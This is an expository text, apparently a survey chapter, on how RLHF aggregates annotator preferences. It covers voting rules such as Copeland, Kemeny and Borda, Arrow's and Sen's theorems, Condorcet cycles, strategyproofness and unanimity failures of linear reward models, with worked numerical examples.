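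The derivation above then needs only one change. Every P(i, j) becomes 1 if a majority prefers i and 0 if a majority prefers j, so a response's total is the number of other responses it beats. Ranking responses by that number is the Copeland rule. In the car-ban example, A beats two responses, B one and C none, so the order is A, B, C. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this method always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and that it respects unanimity when every annotator ranks all the responses.

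A drawback is that close and unanimous votes count the same. With a small penalty on large scores, the fitted gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. A policy trained with a small λ would then produce A almost every time. Xiao and colleagues themselves object that a model that produces only the majority's choice ignores two people out of five.

Xiao and colleagues also try to explain why standard RLHF works well in practice if its voting rule so often overrides majorities. They argue that developers usually pay only one annotator to judge each pair, so every recorded share is 0 or 1, as it would be with majority labels, and the standard fit becomes the Copeland rule. They prove that under this condition the fit ranks a Condorcet winner first and, if the majority verdicts form a consistent ranking, reproduces that ranking.

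But the "majority" for each pair in this result is one person. Suppose a developer draws a separate annotator at random for each pair in the car-ban example. B always beats C, and A has a 60% chance of winning each of its two contests. A therefore comes first by beating both others 36% of the time, while B does so 40% of the time, even though most annotators favour A. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score despite everybody preferring B to C.

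If one person ranked all three responses, as in the InstructGPT project, A's chance would rise to 60%. Either way, a reward model that treats similar prompts alike would presumably average over many such judgements, so split votes would affect the fit again. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" because it results from limited budgets, and they warn that it may disappear if developers collect several judgements per pair.

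### Loss functions for other voting rules

Developers could also keep all the votes and change the loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose two losses meant to reproduce other voting rules. Write Δ for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The standard loss for a comparison is −log σ(Δ), and the alternatives are:

- Soft Kemeny: σ(−Δ/τ). With a small τ, this is close to 1 when the scores contradict the annotator and close to 0 when they agree.
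- Soft Copeland: −tanh[k(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (m/2)Δ². With a large k, the first part is close to −1 for agreement and +1 for contradiction. The second part, with a small m, stops the scores from growing without limit.

The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For the car ban, the order A, B, C contradicts 4 of the 15 comparisons; B, A, C contradicts 5; and B, C, A contradicts 6. A comes first again, but this time the two minority votes in each of A's contests count as contradictions.

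An and colleagues show that the Copeland loss makes the fitted order follow the majority for any single pair considered alone. This doesn't establish that the loss produces a Copeland ranking, because a full ranking involves all the pairs at once. As k grows and m shrinks, the penalty for each wrongly ordered pair becomes proportional to its majority margin, so minimizing the total loss gives the Kemeny rule again. The Copeland and Kemeny rules agree on the winner whenever there is a Condorcet winner, but they can differ when there is none.

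The experiments used only simulated votes over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate, freely adjustable score for each alternative. When the votes mixed hidden contexts, the standard loss often failed to rank the Condorcet winner first, while the Kemeny loss always put it first. Training a language model with the Kemeny loss may be harder, because the loss is nearly flat when the gap between two scores is wide. It therefore barely corrects a pair that the model has confidently put in the wrong order, whereas the standard loss corrects such pairs most strongly. The limits that Arrow proved for voting rules in general apply whichever loss is used.

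### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues leave the voting rule aside and try to show developers where a single score hides a conflict. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns an average m and a spread s for each response, and predicts that annotators prefer the first of two responses with probability

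Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people split evenly over a response against almost every opponent, a wide spread fits the data better than a narrow one. The other version divides the scale into ten levels and gives each response a probability for every level.

To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from the spread of scores within each response. The first version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The ten-level version's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

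Both versions therefore detected the mixture, but a developer with only one dataset would struggle to interpret the result, because an r² of 0.53 meant mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other. The conflict was also unusually sharp, since the researchers had created much of it by relabelling. *Diverging Preferences* tested similar models on real annotators' disagreements, and they identified the disputed pairs only modestly better than guessing.

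The spread can also change which response gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response cautiously, by the value it would fall below in only 1% of contexts. One test prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The model gave the article a higher average than the refusal but also a wider spread, so cautious scoring put the refusal first. Across the 187 pairs, the models trained on both criteria gave these results:

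| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, scored by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, scored by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself. When the researchers used the average, both versions did worse than the standard model, which preferred the harmful response in 47 pairs. The improvement came from cautious scoring, which reduced that number from 60 to 25 in the ten-level version. These are small numbers from one set of prompts, and the researchers tested only how the reward models scored existing responses, without training a chatbot on the scores.

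Cautious scoring suits dangerous requests because a response that is very bad by one standard should probably lose even if it is excellent by another. In the car ban example, though, A would probably have a wider spread than B, since three annotators put A first and two put it last. Scoring by the low end would increase B's lead and give the most influence to whoever liked a response least. The method can't distinguish a warning about safety from a dislike of direct answers, because it estimates how much people disagree about a response but not why. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend that developers read the responses with the widest spreads, and somebody could then decide which objections should count.

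## Arrow's theorem: what no pooling rule can do

In the car-ban example, fitting the reward model to majority labels put A back in first place. This worked because the majorities formed a consistent order, which they don't always do.

Suppose the user asks the same question and the candidates are X, which recommends a ban, Y, which sets out the arguments, and Z, which first asks about the city. Three groups of equal size judge them. Group 1 ranks them X, Y, Z, group 2 ranks them Y, Z, X, and group 3 ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority prefers X to Y (groups 1 and 3), Y to Z (groups 1 and 2), and Z to X (groups 2 and 3). Everyone's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

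To match all three majorities, a reward model would need r(X) > r(Y), r(Y) > r(Z) and r(Z) > r(X), which is impossible. The standard fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts that every comparison will split evenly, when each actually splits two to one. Whichever response the trained model gives, there is another that two thirds of people would prefer.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, when no contest is tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The scores only have to put each pair in the order the majority prefers, whether or not they fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

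### Arrow's conditions

A cleverer rule than majority voting might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are strict limits to what any rule can do. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return one collective ranking. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, he wanted such a rule to meet these conditions:

- Any votes: the rule gives a result whatever rankings people submit.
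- A consistent ranking: the result compares every pair and never goes round in a circle.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences the rule always follows, whatever the others want.

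No rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails to give a consistent ranking when there is a cycle. The Borda count always gives one, but it breaks independence, because whether A ranks above B can depend on where people rank C.

The proof uses the same three rankings as the cycle above. A group is decisive if the rule follows its members whenever they agree about a pair of options, even if everyone else disagrees. The whole population is decisive by unanimity. Suppose we divide any decisive group into two parts. One part ranks the options X, Y, Z, the other ranks them Y, Z, X, and everyone outside the group ranks them Z, X, Y.

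1. Both parts prefer Y to Z, so the rule must rank Y above Z.
2. If the rule ranks X above Z, it has followed the part with the ranking X, Y, Z against everyone else, because nobody else prefers X to Z.
3. If it doesn't, Z is at least level with X. Since Y is above Z, Y must be above X, and the rule has followed the part with the ranking Y, Z, X against everyone else.

Either way, the pooled ranking matches a smaller group's preference between two options, even though everyone else prefers the opposite. By independence, this will hold however people rank the remaining options.

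If the smaller group can impose its preference on one pair of options, it can do so on every pair. Suppose it can impose X over Z. Let its members rank the options X, Z, Y while everyone else puts Z first. The rule ranks X above Z because the group does, and Z above Y because everyone does, so it must rank X above Y, however the others order those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the smaller group is decisive too. Repeating the division eventually leaves a single person, who is the dictator.

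The theorem guarantees only that every rule breaks a condition for some set of votes. In the five-annotator example, majority voting gives a consistent ranking and respects everyone's preference for B over C.

### Does the theorem rule out universal alignment?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He uses Arrow's theorem only for the more modest claim that there is no unique voting rule for training a model while treating all annotators equally. Two companies whose annotators had identical preferences might therefore build different models.

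In his example, 30% of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 2 has the most first-place votes. But if we eliminate response 3, which has the fewest, its supporters move to response 1, which wins 55% to 45%. (The paper seems to swap the names of the two rules.) These votes also form a cycle, and 70% of annotators prefer response 3 to response 1, the winner of the runoff.

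Both of these rules treat annotators equally, as do the Borda count and the Copeland rule. Developers can choose from many egalitarian rules, but none meets all of Arrow's conditions. Mishra recommends that developers state their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. This is sensible, if only because different rules give different results.

The claim about universal alignment depends on a theorem by another economist, Amartya Sen. Sen imagined a prude and a lewd man with a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and held that each should decide for himself whether to read it. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

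If we respect the prude's choice about his own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it". If we respect the lewd man's choice, "the lewd man reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd man reads it", so each option loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and the private choices of even two people.

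Mishra adapts the story to two annotators and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One annotator ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. But this version contains no contradiction, because protecting the choices he wants to protect gives the order 2, 3, 1. That order also respects the one preference the annotators share, for 3 over 1.

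Sen's theorem applies only when people care about one another's private affairs. Mishra gives the example of a student who doesn't want a classroom chatbot to use language she considers racist. If every student cares only about her own conversations, a model that adapts to each user could satisfy them all. The conflict returns when people also care what the chatbot tells others, as many people do with politics.

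### How feedback differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input unworkable. They argue that the conditions worth requiring depend on the decision, and that training a reward model differs from electing a president.

Each annotator sees only a few responses, so a dataset may not show a cycle that exists in the group's preferences, or may show one that doesn't. This can happen in the car-ban example when a separate annotator judges each pair.

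To score responses to new prompts, the reward model has to learn from comparisons between other responses. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives would rule this out, so a reward model that strictly satisfied it would learn nothing about a pair of responses until somebody had compared them. Independence is therefore much less attractive here than in an election with three candidates.

Dai and Fleisig adapt other conditions to RLHF. Their version of unanimity covers people and responses that were not in the training data, and ignores differences smaller than a chosen margin. Their version of the Condorcet condition requires one response to score higher than another when people prefer it by more than the margin *on average*. They say this captures majority preference, but the average preference can differ from the majority's. If three people prefer A to B by 1 point and two prefer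 B to A by 3 points, most people prefer A, but the average preference is for B. This definition already avoids Arrow's problem because it counts how strongly people feel, and averages can't form a cycle.

### Ways around the theorem

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. If annotators also rated each response out of ten, a developer could add up the ratings and always get a consistent order. But one person's 9 may mean the same as another's 6, and people who want to influence the result can exaggerate their ratings.

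People's preferences may also be less varied than Arrow allowed for. Suppose the responses lie along a line, perhaps from cautious to blunt, and each annotator has a favourite point on it and likes responses less the further they are from that point. Majorities then never form a cycle, and with an odd number of annotators, the median annotator's favourite response beats all the others. With three responses, this pattern requires that nobody puts the middle one last. The car-ban votes fit, since nobody puts B last, and the median annotator is one of the three who favour A. In the cycle with X, Y and Z, every response is somebody's last choice, so no line fits. Real responses differ in length, tone, politics and much else, so a single line is unlikely to capture all their differences.

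A policy could also randomise over X, Y and Z, an idea behind Nash learning from human feedback, which has its own section below.

According to Conitzer and colleagues, the main lesson of the research since Arrow is to weaken independence. This allows many rules, but they can disagree. In the first section's 23-voter example, the three rules chose different winners because the majorities formed a cycle, with A beating B by 12 to 11, B beating C by 13 to 10, and C beating A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs rule discards the narrowest win, A's over B, and puts B first. The Borda count puts C first, and a runoff elects A. Each winner loses to another option by a majority, and Arrow's theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

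Finally, a developer could give each group its own system. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who split up and go to different restaurants. Developers could form the groups in advance, for example by country, or after seeing people's feedback. The earlier sections suggest that countries would be a poor choice for everyday prompts, because most of the disagreement was between people in the same country. Separate systems may also divide people unnecessarily or conflict with each other, and a national government may need one system for everybody. People within each group will still disagree somewhat, so the developer needs an aggregation rule there too.

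### How often majorities form a cycle

Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of cases with three responses contain a cycle. People can rank three responses in six ways. The researchers simulated populations by randomly drawing the share of people with each ranking, with every combination of shares equally likely. The estimate is a reasonable starting point if we know nothing about a population, but cycles will be rarer if most people agree that one of the responses is bad.

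The researchers also prove that with at least three annotators, cycles become almost certain as the number of *responses* grows. They show this for annotators who rank at random, and for a less extreme case called the Luce model, in which each response has a fixed weight and an annotator fills in a ranking from the top, choosing the next response with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits. The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero, though more slowly. With three annotators and n responses, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses would cut it to about a tenth.

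Liu and colleagues' proof is too weak to support their conclusion that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. In the Luce model, an annotator ranks response i above response j with probability w(i)/[w(i) + w(j)], where w(i) is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a single score for each response describes the whole population perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel's rankings vary by chance, especially when many responses are almost equally good. For any fixed list of responses with different weights, asking enough annotators would make the cycles disappear. But a conflict between groups with different values, like the one over X, Y and Z, would remain however many people the developer asked.

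A cycle also matters less if it doesn't involve the best response. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. If a model always gave the fourth response, no majority would prefer any of the others.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, connect cycles to the design of the reward model. (They describe the result above as one about growing numbers of annotators, which is a mistake.) A reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculates a score from them. If two responses have the same embedding, they must get the same score. The researchers prove that the model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of people's choices, has exactly two parts:

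excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can fit, even when the embedding tells the responses apart. A more detailed embedding reduces the embedding loss but can expose more cycles, which add to the agreement cost.

For example, if X has only the first of two features, Y has only the second and Z has both, an embedding that records only the first feature can't distinguish X from Z. The model then predicts an even split between them, although two thirds of people prefer Z. An embedding with both features can distinguish all three, but the scores still can't match these preferences. To match a two-to-one majority, the winner's score must be log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the loser's. Those gaps would add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but the gaps between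 any three scores always add up to zero around a cycle.

Dong and colleagues conclude that an embedding can be too detailed as well as too crude. In their experiments on synthetic votes and on real preferences about jokes and sushi, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. But a model with a more detailed embedding could always ignore the extra detail and give the same scores, so the lowest loss it can reach on the same preferences can't be higher. In the example with X, Y and Z, the best fit with either embedding predicts an even split in every contest, and the total loss is the same. The intermediate optimum in the experiments presumably comes from how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. It is safer to conclude that a larger reward model won't resolve a cycle.

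These experiments also don't measure how common cycles are, because the agreement cost is positive whenever the margins fail to add up, even if there is no cycle, as in the car-ban votes. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence of real cycles, but it is about voters, not annotators. To count cycles in human feedback, researchers would need many people to rank the same three or more responses. In PRISM only one person saw each set of replies, and in Community Alignment annotators chose only their favourite of four responses, so the order of the other three is unknown.

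### Annotators who vote strategically

Breaking independence also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if a voting rule always picks a single winner, and at least three options can win, then either one person dictates the result or somebody will sometimes do better by lying.

The previous section showed that under the Borda count, two of the three annotators who favour A can make A win by ranking C above B. If all three do this, A gets 6 wins, C gets 5 and B gets 4.

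Whether the lie helps them depends on the penalty λ that keeps the policy close to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives all three responses equally often. With λ = 0.1, the lie raises A's share of the trained policy's responses from about 5% to 93%. With λ = 1, A's share rises only from 38% to 43%, while C's rises from 11% to 33%. All five annotators think C is worse than B, so the three liars would probably regret lying in that case. They would also need to know fairly well how the other two will vote, and Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to manipulate when they lack such information. Dai and Fleisig consider the problem less pressing in RLHF, where there are very many possible responses and the result is a set of scores instead of one winner.

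In principle, one liar can still do severe damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a method that tries to maximise average welfare. All the other annotators value a feature that only one response has. The liar benefits very slightly from another response, which also has plenty of a feature that nobody cares about. The liar claims to value that unwanted feature as much as all the others together value theirs, so the method chooses the liar's response, which is almost worthless to everyone.

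A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. For a team of forty, like InstructGPT's, that limit is one fortieth.

The proof treats training as an election. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two responses. Suppose each of k annotators has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. Following one annotator produces a total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce nearly k. Picking an annotator at random is no better, because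 each favourite pleases only one person. A method that always chooses between the same two responses can do just as badly when nobody wants either.

Cases this bad may be rare among real annotators. The Malaysian participants in *Hidden Consensus* often accepted several responses to a prompt, and if most of the others accept one annotator's favourite, following that annotator does much less harm. The bound shows what a developer risks by insisting on a complete guarantee.

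Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that leaves annotators with little to gain by lying. It estimates a separate reward for each annotator, as a list of weights on features of the response, and takes the median weight for each feature. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate why medians help. Suppose one annotator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If all three report honestly, the average is 5, but the first annotator can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 whether the first annotator reports 3 or 0.

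With this method, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as each person judges more pairs. The policy also approaches the best average welfare as the number of annotators grows, provided each supplies enough comparisons. The guarantee assumes that training can adjust every feature of a response independently, which is doubtful for language because a response can hardly become shorter and more thorough at once. It also requires enough comparisons from each person to estimate a personal reward, and most annotation projects are not organised that way.

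### Making the rule an explicit step

Since every pooling rule has some defect, Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers choose a rule deliberately and make it a visible step in training. They call this reinforcement learning from *collective* human feedback. In the simplest version, a jury ranks the candidate responses to each prompt, a voting rule merges the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking.

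For the car ban, a developer using the Borda count would train on the order B, A, C, and one using the Copeland rule would train on A, B, C. Neither order contains a cycle, so a single score can represent either one. The developer could also publish the rule, as Mishra recommends. But a jury of five costs about five times as much as a single annotator, and the merged ranking, like majority labels, doesn't show how close each vote was.

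In another version, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then simulates ratings from a representative sample of the population and combines them by a chosen rule. This could correct for a team in which some groups are missing or overrepresented, and it needs no jury for each prompt. But it depends on how well people's characteristics predict their judgements. In DICES, members of the same demographic group often disagreed with one another. A model given only people's demographics would predict the same rating for all of them, so the simulated population would disagree less than the real one.

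## A unanimous preference overruled: limits of the fitted reward function

Arrow's theorem means that every rule breaks some condition, but rarely unanimity, which Halpern and colleagues point out every standard voting rule respects. The standard fit also respects it when each response has its own free score, because the fit then follows the Borda count. But real reward models compute every score from shared parameters, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a reward fitted in the usual way can then break unanimity by scoring a response below one that every annotator likes less.

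### Scores from features

The proof uses a simplified reward model, which the paper calls the *linear social choice model*. Each response is a list of d numbers, its features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + θ₂x₂(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y).

Training fits the weights θ but not the features. In practice, this means keeping a language model's embedding of each response fixed and fitting only the last layer, which turns the embedding into a score. Each annotator also has their own weights and ranks responses by the weighted sum of the features. Annotators therefore notice the same features and differ only in how much they like or dislike each one.

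A loss adds up a penalty ℓ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) over all comparisons. The theorem applies whenever ℓ never decreases, is convex (its slope never falls), and gives some correctly ordered pair a smaller penalty than a tie. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions. For any such loss, there are responses and annotators for which the best-fitting weights reverse a unanimous preference. The best-fitting weights can also contradict the majority when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking that other weights would reproduce. Both failures can happen even if the developer knows every annotator's complete ranking.

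### A counterexample with two features

Suppose the features are directness and clarity. Three annotators value the two equally, while two others dislike directness and don't care about clarity. They first compare three responses, whose scores for directness and clarity are (2, 1) for D, (1, 1) for E and (0, 0) for F. The first three annotators rank them D, E, F and the other two rank them F, E, D, so every pairwise comparison splits three to two.

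With free scores, the Bradley–Terry fit would space the responses evenly, at about 0.54 for D, 0.27 for E and 0 for F. A weighted sum can match these scores exactly. D is one unit more direct than E and equally clear, so a unit of directness must be worth 0.27. E is one unit more direct than F and also one unit clearer, but the gap is still 0.27. Clarity therefore gets a weight of zero, although three of the five annotators value it as much as directness and nobody dislikes it.

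The proof then adds a near-copy of each response. The copies of D and E are slightly less direct, say by 0.01. The copy of F, called G, is 0.01 less direct and 0.02 clearer. (The published proof contains an error here. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that it can be corrected, and these coordinates for G avoid it.) Fitting all six responses gives weights of about 0.26 for directness and 0.02 for clarity.

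| Response | Directness, clarity | Value to the three | Value to the two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| E | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| F | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All five annotators prefer G to F, but the reward model ranks F slightly higher. If the starting model produced both equally often, a policy trained with λ = 0.1 would produce F about 2% more often than G. The reversal depends on G being very close to F. If the copies differed from the originals by five times as much, the same fit would rank G first.

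### Why a small unanimous difference loses

With free scores, each response's predicted wins had to add up to its actual wins. A linear reward has to satisfy a different condition at the lowest point of the loss:

Σ [P(i, j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))] × (x(i) − x(j)) = 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs and x(i) is the list of features of response i. This gives one equation per feature instead of one per response, so in the example two equations have to settle the order of six responses.

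Each comparison changes the weights in proportion to both the prediction error and the difference between the two responses. The prediction for G against F is about 50% when the true share is 100%, which is a large error, but the responses differ by only 0.01 and 0.02, so the comparison has very little effect. D and F differ by 2 and 1, and several comparisons with differences that large easily outweigh it, even when each has only a modest error.

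If the annotators agreed about everything, fitting could keep increasing the weights until even tiny differences counted. Disagreement prevents this, because a wide gap between two scores adds a large loss whenever an annotator prefers the lower-scored option. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this limit to a budget that common or large differences mostly use up.

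They show that fixing the total length of the fitted weights can cause the problem even with a single annotator. Suppose she gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, and compares responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). She ranks the third response above the second. If the fitted weights must have a total length of 1, the first feature gets nearly all the weight, because the largest differences between the responses are almost entirely in that feature. The third response then scores about −0.01 and comes last.

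### A voting rule that restores unanimity

Fitting to majority labels, which gave A first place in the car-ban example, doesn't solve this problem. With a linear reward, it reproduces the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can. But the paper proves that every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. When no set of weights can match all the majorities, the rule has to contradict some of them, and it treats a five-to-zero vote the same as a three-to-two vote.

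The researchers therefore design a rule that also uses the unanimous votes, which they call *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*:

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins.
2. Rule out every ranking that no set of weights can produce, and every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference.
3. Take the response with the most wins. If it comes first in any remaining ranking, give it first place. Otherwise try the response with the next most wins, and so on.
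4. Keep first place fixed and fill second place in the same way, then continue to the last place.
5. Return weights that produce the finished ranking.

This rule respects unanimity and reproduces the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. A response that most annotators rank first always wins, and moving a winner up someone's ranking never makes it lose. In the example with D, E, F and G, the majority ranking is that of the three annotators, so the rule returns that ranking, which puts G above F, and the other two annotators have no effect on the result.

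The rule is much harder to use in training than a loss. With a loss, training can use a few comparisons at a time and adjust the weights after each batch. The rule requires the majority winner of every pair, and whether the vote was unanimous, before it can fill first place. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) remarks that alignment practice has pushed the shortage of feedback from each person "to an extreme". The rule's designers suggest estimating the missing votes from a sample, or inferring each annotator's full ranking from a few answers. But a sample can't prove that a vote was unanimous, because someone outside it might disagree.

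The computation also grows quickly with the number of responses. Each attempt to fill a place requires solving a small optimisation problem, and 2,000 responses could mean about two million of these problems. Nasipuri and colleagues add that the rule returns nothing if no set of weights respects all the unanimous preferences at once. The rule's designers exclude this case by assuming that every annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features, but real annotators may care about something the features don't capture.

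Nasipuri and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation and always gives an answer. It solves one optimisation problem, adding a correction to each response's score and keeping the total correction as small as possible while satisfying the unanimous preferences and the majority preferences that remain after cycles are broken. The corrections exist only for responses on the list, so they can't help to score a new one. A second version therefore also penalises the weights for comparisons they would get wrong without the corrections.

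### Larger models and more even comparisons

A reward function more flexible than a weighted sum can still reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy studied two such functions in theory, while keeping the annotators' own preferences linear. The first was a polynomial, which can also use squares and products of the features. They prove that the best-fitting polynomial of any fixed degree can fail in this way. Their construction needs 4 responses for a weighted sum and 14 for a polynomial of degree three. The second was a neural network with one hidden layer, which can also reverse a unanimous preference at any fixed width of two or more units, with a suitable limit on the size of its parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

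These proofs fix the reward model first and then construct responses on which it violates unanimity. A developer instead starts with a fixed dataset and chooses the model. A large enough network could give every distinct response in that dataset its own score, and unanimity would hold again for those responses, provided training found the best fit. The theorems show that no fixed polynomial or small network of this kind is safe for all possible data, but not how often a very large model would fail on the data it actually receives.

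Hollender and Kraiczy's other approach changes the comparisons. For a linear annotator, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, which we can picture as an arrow. Suppose the arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two annotators have different priorities. Then the best-fitting linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those between responses that nobody compared. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and many others.

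The proof starts with fitted weights that reverse a preference every annotator shares. The developer can tilt these weights towards that preference without changing their length, in a way that brings them closer to every annotator's own weights. When the comparisons are perfectly even, closer weights mean a lower loss for each annotator, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

Both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail if the directions are even but the lengths vary. A developer could fix the lengths by rescaling every difference to the same size, but a choice between two nearly identical responses would then have as much influence as a choice between very different ones, and annotators are probably least reliable when the responses are so similar. Making the directions even is harder, since an embedding may have hundreds of features, and Hollender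 and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons this would take.

Even comparisons don't guarantee agreement with majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that such agreement should be guaranteed. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, agreeing with every majority means adopting the first set completely, and a shift of two percentage points would mean adopting the second instead. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that a compromise between the two may often be better.

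### Written principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters most when the voters aren't people. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares responses according to written principles. Each principle then serves as a voter. One might rank responses by how helpful they are, for instance, and another by how harmless. Unanimity requires that a response get a higher reward if it is better on every principle. That requirement is hard to dispute, and with only a few principles, one response should often be better on all of them.

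Hollender and Kraiczy's four-response example shows that the fitted reward can contradict both principles. Suppose two thirds of the votes are based on helpfulness and one third on harmlessness. The first response is slightly more helpful and slightly less harmful than the second. The third and fourth are much more helpful than those two, and much more harmful. The principles disagree about every pair except the first and second responses, and the fit sets its weights to match the score gaps between the disputed responses. Hollender and Kraiczy position the responses so that only negative weights on both features can do this. The fitted reward therefore falls as a response becomes more helpful or less harmful, and it ranks the first response below the second even though both principles favour the first.

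The example assumes that helpfulness and harmlessness are each a fixed direction in the space of features, which Hollender and Kraiczy call a simplification. A developer who uses principles can at least check for the problem easily. A language model can judge the same pair of responses by every principle, so the developer could collect the pairs where every principle favors the same response and count how often the reward model favors the other one.

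### Reversals in practice

Unanimity becomes rare as a group grows. If every pair split annotators 84 to 16, which would match InstructGPT's agreement rate, five people chosen at random would all agree on about 42% of pairs, but forty would all agree on only 0.1%. Halpern and colleagues defend the requirement anyway, because a method that can ignore a unanimous vote can ignore the strongest possible consensus. The fit can override a 95% majority on a small difference just as easily, since that majority affects the weights even less than a unanimous vote would.

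A second reservation is that developers often train the features along with the last layer, which is why Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case. Training the features could move F and G further apart until their order came out right, but nothing ensures this. Dong and colleagues prove that training the features and the scores together isn't guaranteed to reach the best balance between distinguishing responses and fitting one score to people who disagree. Their result concerns the overall loss and doesn't directly address unanimity.

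Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals on real votes. They used rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. For each question, five people ranked four machine-written statements. In each trial, the researchers took 500 questions, converted each statement into 768 features with a standard text-embedding model, and fitted a linear reward.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
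|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' second version | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The researchers' overall totals imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so the Bradley–Terry fit reversed roughly 17 unanimous preferences per trial. Another set of weights on the same features avoided about four in five of these reversals, so the features didn't force most of them. But the researchers appear to have counted reversals on the same votes they used for fitting. With 768 weights and about 3,000 pairs, some of the second method's advantage may disappear on new questions.

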